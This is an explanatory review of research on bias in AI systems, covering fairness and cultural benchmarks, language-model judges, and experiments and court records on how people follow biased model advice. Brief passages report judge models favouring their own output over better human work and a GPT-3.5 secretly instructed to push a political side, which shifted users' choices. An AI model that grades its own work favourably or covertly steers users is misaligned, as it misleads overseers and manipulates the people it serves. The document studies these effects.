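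Even a stable result can mislead because of how error is measured. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models gave similar answers, close to the middle of nearly every scale, whichever country they were meant to represent. If a model answers 50 out of 100 for every country, it will be off by 2 for a country whose people average 52 and by 40 for one whose people average 90. The model would appear biased against the second country on a simple measure of error, although its answers carry equally little information about both. The study therefore used a measure that also accounts for how far a model's answers are from the global average.

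Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o favoured people in some countries over people in others when it had to choose whose lives to save. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries using two response scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale that included one.

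They take this as a sign that the format created the preference. But a neutral option can also hide a real preference. When researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, it gave only compliments, yet it linked African American dialect with negative traits. The forced choice is the more realistic test for a system that has to rank patients for one hospital bed, because that system has no neutral option. A chatbot that answers questions about the value of life can stay neutral, so its test should include that option. The two results are compatible if GPT-4o has a weak preference that appears only when nothing else decides the answer.

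### Tests that reward identical treatment

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that on 32 of them a model scores best by treating all groups alike. Those 32 benchmarks could not have detected the mistake behind Gemini's images of racially diverse German soldiers.

That standard is right for a loan application but wrong for deciding, for example, whether a clothes shop that bans headwear may reject a job applicant for wearing a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion, so the shop may reject someone for wearing the cap but generally not for wearing the hijab.

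Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four benchmarks concern facts, such as employment law or which religious groups faced persecution in a country. The other four concern values, such as whether a stereotype harms one group more than another.

They report two scores. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on the questions where the groups differ. Contextual awareness is the share of a model's distinctions that were right. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ and never picks the wrong one. It also picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 questions where they don't differ. Its difference awareness is 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 out of 800, or 0.75. A model that always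 answers "both the same" has a difference awareness of zero, although it would do very well on most of the older tests.

Of the ten models in the study, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest on two popular older tests, between 0.95 and 1. They seldom scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks, where guessing would give 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so they made fewer wrong distinctions without recognising more of the right ones.

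The factual questions provide stronger evidence, because a wrong answer about employment law is wrong whatever one's view of fairness. On the questions about values, a low score may reflect disagreement with the benchmark's values. For example, someone who thinks an insult to Europeans is as bad as the same insult to Africans would fail one of these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging the eight scores, so that users can choose the benchmarks whose values they share. Half of the benchmarks are also specific to the United States.

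### What the test questions are about

A general test of ability can favour one group through its choice of questions. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. A translated question about American law still tests knowledge of American law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had people label a sample of the questions and found that 28 percent required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9 percent were about North America or Europe. Models ranked differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on the rest.

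An invented example shows how the mixture of questions affects a ranking. Two models each score 70 percent on questions that need no cultural knowledge. On questions about the West, the first scores 80 percent and the second 60. On questions about the rest of the world, the first scores 40 percent and the second 60. If 28 percent of the test questions are cultural and 85 percent of those are about the West, the first model wins by about 4 points overall. If the cultural questions were divided equally between the West and the rest of the world, the two models would tie.

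The mix of people in a test matters in the same way, and it can even reverse a comparison. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) mentions the general form of this problem, Simpson's paradox. Suppose one company tests its face recognition program on 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and it gets 90 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B right. Another company tests its program on 100 people from group A and 900 from group B, and it gets 95 percent of group A and 65 percent of group B right. The second program is better for both groups, but its overall accuracy is 68 percent and the first program's is 87 percent, so a buyer who sees only the totals would choose the worse program.

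Standard image benchmarks have a similar slant. Pouget and colleagues' English-only filter raised scores on benchmarks that include tests derived from ImageNet and COCO. Because so many of ImageNet's pictures are American, recognising American kitchens raises a model's score there more than recognising Ghanaian ones. A team that judges its data by these scores would therefore see the filter as an improvement.

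### Language models as judges

Marking open-ended answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model instead. Gohari Sadr and colleagues, for example, used one to judge replies about Persian politeness. If the judge is biased toward certain answers, that bias affects the scores of every model it marks.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) finds such preferences automatically. It starts with pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. A strong language model adds an appealing feature, such as novelty, to the wrong answer while keeping it wrong. If the judge then chooses wrong answers more often, the method records a preference for that feature. The judge must also explain its mistakes, and the strong model searches these explanations for further preferences to test.

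These features raised the average error rate of seven fairly small judges on the JudgeBench test by 6.9 percentage points. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although the judges had initially been most accurate there. With the rewritten answers, the error rate of the judge based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 41.7 to 52.5 percent, which is slightly worse than chance.

Part of the effect comes from length. On another test, the rewriting raised the same judge's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 percent, but the rate fell to 27.9 percent when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to about their original length. Length seems to explain most of the increase on this test, though the researchers rightly conclude that it does not explain all of it. The true share is uncertain because cutting an answer may also remove the feature they had added.

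The researchers then built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, from 1,178 rewritten pairs that had already fooled another model, Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7 percent of them, and the best of five judges, a Doubao model, did so in 20.4 percent. The high error rates show that different companies' models share many of the same weaknesses, so asking several models to vote may not cancel them out. Because the pairs were selected this way, the rates don't estimate how often the judges fail in ordinary use.

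Current models still have at least one such preference. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, so a laboratory that let its models grade the work could have overrated them.

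Neither study compares groups of people. A judge's preference for certain features becomes a bias against groups whose answers have those features less often. If a judge favours answers that resemble its own, it may mark down an essay in Nigerian English that a teacher in Lagos would praise. Reward models, which score answers during training, show gaps of this kind for African American English. An experiment could test judges used only for evaluation by having them mark the same answers in several varieties of English and comparing their marks with those of local teachers.

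### Hiding a bias and causing one

There is strong evidence that poor tests hide biases. Models scored nearly perfectly on the older fairness tests but often failed questions about real differences between groups, and ImageNet scores rose while models got worse at recognising pictures from poorer households. In both cases researchers found the problem by giving the same models a second test, so other explanations are unlikely.

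It is harder to show that poor tests cause biases. A test can do this only through people who act on its results, by choosing one model over another or by changing how they train the next one. The experiment with image models comes close to showing this. If a team trains one model on English data and another on worldwide data, it will keep the English one if it chooses by ImageNet score, and the worldwide one if it chooses by a test of cultural understanding. The two models are the same in both cases, so the choice of test alone determines which one people get. But this is an inference about what such a team would do, and the experiment did not measure how many developers chose the English filter because of its scores.

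Wang and colleagues took four instructions that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes, and added them to the questions for three of the larger models. These instructions reflect the same idea of fairness as the older tests. The models became worse at recognising real differences in nearly every case, except on the benchmark on asylum claims. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. A developer who adopted these instructions to do well on the older tests would therefore introduce factual errors about groups. The study changed only the prompts, so it does not show that training towards the same tests has the same effect, although Gemini's pictures suggest that it could.

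Even when a test guides development, developers are choosing among biases that data and training have produced. The English-only model is worse at recognising Ghanaian kitchens because its training data contained too few of them, and the benchmark is why nobody corrected this.

One reply is that both problems are failures of measurement, and that better tests would fix them. Some evidence supports this. Pouget and colleagues trained on worldwide data first, and standard image scores alone would not have shown that this order was an improvement. The search for fairer face-recognition networks likewise depended on measuring the gap between men and women as well as overall error.

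Lai and colleagues also used their list of judges' weaknesses to improve the judges. They rewrote the worse answers in a preference dataset to include the misleading features, then trained two models on the result. This slightly lowered both models' error rates as judges, whereas training on the original dataset raised them. Mistral 7B's error rate was 14.3 percent before training, 13.3 percent after training on the rewritten dataset, and 20.6 percent after training on the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding rates were 21.5, 20.3, and 23.2 percent.

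Testing for a gap between groups requires enough people from each group and some record of each person's group. Even with both, better measurement cannot settle a disagreement about what to measure. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias has a meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference, and COMPAS is an example. Perfect records of every crime in Broward County would correct the base rates in Chouldechova's identity. If the corrected rates still differed, the county would have to decide whether a high-risk rating should correspond to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, or whether people who do not reoffend should be equally likely to get that rating in both groups.

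## Experiments on how people read and use model outputs

Even if Broward County settled what a high-risk rating should mean, a judge would still have to read it and decide what to do with the defendant. That step can add bias that is not in the ratings. Bias here means a difference in how people treat groups after seeing a model's output.

People can misread a model's output, as hospitals did when they used an accurate forecast of spending as a measure of illness. They can also follow recommendations more often for one group than another. Suppose a tool recommends release for 700 of 1,000 white defendants and 700 of 1,000 Black defendants, so an audit of its recommendations would find no gap. If judges follow the release recommendations in 80 percent of the white cases and 60 percent of the Black cases, and release nobody else, they release 560 white defendants and 420 Black defendants.

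### A recommendation and a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) kept a biased model's output the same and changed the sentence that conveyed it. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose for each whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

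One group decided without advice. The others saw advice from a language model, which for some participants suggested calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Some of these participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", whenever the recommendation would have been to call the police.

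The table gives the odds of calling the police for one group of men divided by the odds for the other.

| | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians: African American / white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim / religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others: African American / white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim / religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

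Only the ratios in the middle column differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30 percent of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40 percent of African American men. Clinical training did not clearly protect against this bias.

A significant effect for one wording and none for the other does not prove that the wording mattered, because the two effects could still be close. A rough comparison of the published confidence intervals shows that the effects of recommendations and flags clearly differed for Muslim men, but for African American men the difference could be due to chance. The evidence on whether people followed the advice is stronger. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect.

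The flag therefore did no harm mainly because people ignored it. Participants without clinical training also ignored the unbiased model's flags, and a flag that nobody acts on is useless in a real emergency. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model raised so many flags that clinicians found them unreasonable. If so, an equally biased model that raised fewer flags might have influenced them.

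The result for people without advice may also understate their own bias, because the summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have put participants on their guard. They might have shown bias if only a name or an accent had suggested a person's race or religion.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky made a similar change with real defendants. Pretrial officers there answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each defendant and added up the points to get a score from 0 to 24. They then told the judge, usually by telephone, whether the risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Officers still calculated the scores the same way. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that about 90 percent of cases were already low or moderate risk before the law,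 but judges had waived money bail in only 32 percent of those.

Albright (2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. After the law took effect, judges waived money bail about 15 percentage points more often in low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation of leniency and a score of 14 did not. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before it, the gap was already 6.1 points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of these defendants had felony convictions. The difference of 7.6 points is the estimated effect of the recommendation. The law also required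 judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to 6.2 points. That is still a large effect, since judges waived money bail in only 16 percent of cases with a score of 14.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame for a bad release. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, whereas nobody finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. After 2011, a lenient judge could point to the legislature's recommendation.

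Another version of the paper compares the effects by race. Before the law took effect, judges were about equally lenient towards Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised leniency by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because a larger share of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

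Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges trusting the recommendation less when the defendant was Black. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer significant. Judges who saw many Black defendants had responded less to the recommendation in general. A judge could therefore treat every defendant alike and still contribute to a statewide racial gap.

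The study provides good evidence that uneven use of the recommendation created a racial gap, but it cannot establish why some judges used it less. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural. The records also do not show what judges and officers discussed, and they cover only about three months before the law.

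### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, the guidelines recommended keeping offenders with low scores out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that offenders just below the cut-off for this recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Offenders just below and just above the cut-off are nearly alike, so this is strong evidence that judges used the scores. But the evidence applies only to cases near the cut-off, and judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations against incarceration.

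To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for scoring with other offenders, before and after the change. The incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders stayed the same even though the tool could only recommend leniency, apparently because judges became harsher towards people who got no recommendation. The tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences for high scorers, but sex offenders' sentences fell by about 24 percent on average. Judges seem to have read the absence of a warning as reassurance, which the state had not intended. As in Kentucky, a low score may also have protected lenient judges from blame.

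Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, though their estimates cannot rule out a 12 percent increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This result deserves less weight than the statewide one because it covers only some of the courts. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), emphasises instead that judges' discretion limited the effect of the scores, and that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety.

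Judges can also protect a group by following the tool selectively. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with similar scores and guideline sentences. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 percentage points.

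Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision-making* describes an experiment in which 340 judges read hypothetical cases that differed only in the defendant's social class and in whether the file included risk information. The information made judges less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. Although the cases were hypothetical, the design isolates interpretation better than the court records from either state do, because the same information moved decisions in opposite directions. Court records cannot show how a judge would have treated the same defendant with a different background.

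According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), most American courts now use risk assessment tools before trial. Judges do not always use the tools available to them. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania judges left unused. The reasons included county customs about presentence reports and poor delivery of the information to judges. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

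### Learning a model's bias

In these courts, people responded to advice about the case in front of them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a model's bias also changes the judgements people make before they see its advice. In the main task, bias means a tendency towards one answer and is unrelated to groups of people.

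Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad than happy, but participants answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image network on these answers, and it answered "sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

To find out why the network exaggerated the lean, they trained it on two artificial sets of labels. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point lean towards "sad", the network reproduced that lean. When the labels were random with the same lean, it answered "sad" every time. If pictures carry no information about their labels, always giving the more common answer is right 53 percent of the time, and no other strategy does better. The network therefore amplified a lean that came from people because its training objective rewarded accuracy on noisy labels.

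New participants first did the task alone and answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. In each of the next 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad" 56.3 percent of the time on average and 61.4 percent in the final block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased. The network had less influence when the researchers presented it as a person, so some of the effect came from the belief that the answers were from an AI.

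Participants had only half a second to judge 12 faces, so following a confident partner was sensible when they were unsure. People who worked with an accurate network got better at the task. Glickman and Sharot also report bias from AI in other tasks, including one with a widely used image generator.

They describe a snowball effect, but the faces experiment covers only one turn of the loop, because nobody trained a second network on the more biased answers. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) simulated many turns, with software that chose what users saw and then learned from their responses. By the end, the software was likely to hide 4 percent of the items a user would have found relevant in one simulation, and 75 percent in another based on real ratings. The simulated users could not learn to distrust the software,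 though real users might.

### Choosing whom to interview

Many employers rely on human review to catch bias in hiring software. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. The researchers tested this safeguard in 2025 with 528 people. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Names and memberships in student and heritage groups signalled each candidate's race. All the candidates were men, and the researchers had matched the quality of the white and non-white candidates' work histories.

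The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the amount and direction of bias. Moderately biased recommendations reproduced the preferences of real language models. For high-status jobs with white and Black candidates, for example, 83.5 percent of the recommendations favoured white candidates. Severely biased recommendations always favoured one group.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no software recommendations or unbiased ones, but chose the favoured group up to 90 percent of the time when the recommendations were biased. HR Dive reports that participants were as biased as the software when its bias was moderate, and only slightly less biased when it was severe.

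They also followed recommendations that went against common stereotypes, such as those favouring non-white candidates for high-status jobs, so they were probably not using the software mainly as cover for their own prejudice. Neither their stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on an implicit association test, which infers unconscious associations from reaction times, predicted their choices.

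The experiment probably overstates how much people would follow the software when one candidate is clearly better. The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the software, and they had little other information to base a choice on. A recruiter who will have to work with the new employee has more reason to check the software's recommendation. But close decisions are common in hiring, so a bias that affects only them can still exclude many people.

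### Whether people notice

Human review can work only if the reviewer suspects that something is wrong. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people saw examples of the training pictures for a system that recognises emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In others, all the faces were white. When asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, most participants did not report a bias. Black participants were more likely to report one, though often only when the sad faces were mostly Black. Participants generally became suspicious once they saw the system make more mistakes with Black faces.

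Participants may still have noticed the pattern in the pictures. They were asked how the system treated people, and someone could see that the sad faces were Black without realising that a network would learn to predict emotion from race. Judging a system by its errors is also reasonable, since the balance of the training data does not always determine whether there is a gap.

Most users, however, see too few outputs to judge a system by its errors. Suppose a model recommends sending police for 70 percent of Black men and 40 percent of white men in otherwise similar emergencies, and a dispatcher sees four cases of each. About 29 percent of dispatchers would see the model recommend police at least as often for the white men as for the Black men. Someone with records of a thousand calls would easily find the bias.

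People affected by a biased decision may not object to it either. *For Me or Against Me?* reports experiments in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from an AI than from a person.

Distrusting the advice does not fully protect people from its bias. In the hiring experiment, participants' opinions of the recommendations affected their choices, but some who thought the recommendations poor or unimportant were still susceptible to the bias.

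### What has helped

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people reduce a model's bias or add to it, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. In their own study, participants who took the implicit association test before choosing candidates, instead of afterwards, were up to 13 percent more likely to select people who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The researchers assigned the order at random, so the test probably caused the change. But it is only a partial remedy, because pushing people away from stereotypes does not necessarily help them spot biased advice. If the software already favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs, the same push would add to its bias.

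Changing the wording, as Adam and colleagues did, does not require anyone to recognise the bias, but its effect in court is harder to predict. In Kentucky, as in the crisis-line experiment, a recommendation moved decisions more than a description of risk did, but the gap between groups had a different cause. In the crisis-line experiment, people followed biased advice from the model. In Kentucky, the advice was the same for everyone with a low or moderate score, but judges followed it unevenly. Replacing a recommendation with a flag should help with biased advice, but in Kentucky it would also have removed a reform that made judges more lenient towards both groups.

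The laboratory studies can identify the cause of a change more reliably than court records can, because researchers assign the advice at random. But their participants don't face voters, victims or employers, and these pressures may explain much of what the judges did. Court records cover decisions made under those pressures, but only in particular states and with particular tools. No comparable workplace records support the hiring result. The 90 percent figure comes from a short online task, and recruiters may behave differently.

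### Assistants that explain themselves

The advice in most of these experiments was a single label or sentence. A chat assistant gives reasons and answers questions, which might help users find its mistakes or make a biased answer more convincing.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Bias here means favouring one political side. In one task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, discussed the plan with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5 points and cut public safety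 by 6.6.

Participants who recognised the model's bias changed their opinions about as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI changed theirs slightly less, but the researchers had not assigned that knowledge at random, so the difference may be due to something else, such as education or confidence. The study measured opinions straight after the conversation, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted. The models also had instructions to take a side, which may make them more one-sided than an ordinary assistant.

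Conversation therefore did not protect people from a biased model, though the study did not compare conversation with a recommendation alone. Research on explanations in other tasks is mixed. Wilson et al. cite experiments in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and others in which the benefit depended on the type of explanation or how hard the task was. Adam et al. cite evidence that making a model easier to interpret can make people worse at detecting its mistakes. Dohnány et al. argue that a chatbot and a vulnerable user may strengthen each other's beliefs over longer periods, but their proposal is theoretical.

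Chat also makes it harder to use careful wording as a remedy. The designers of the crisis-line tool could limit it to raising flags, but a recruiter who gets a neutral summary of two candidates from an assistant can ask which one to hire, and the answer will be a recommendation. In Fisher and colleagues' study, about 6 percent of participants asked for the model's opinion when they were learning about an unfamiliar political topic, but 48 percent did when they had to settle a budget.
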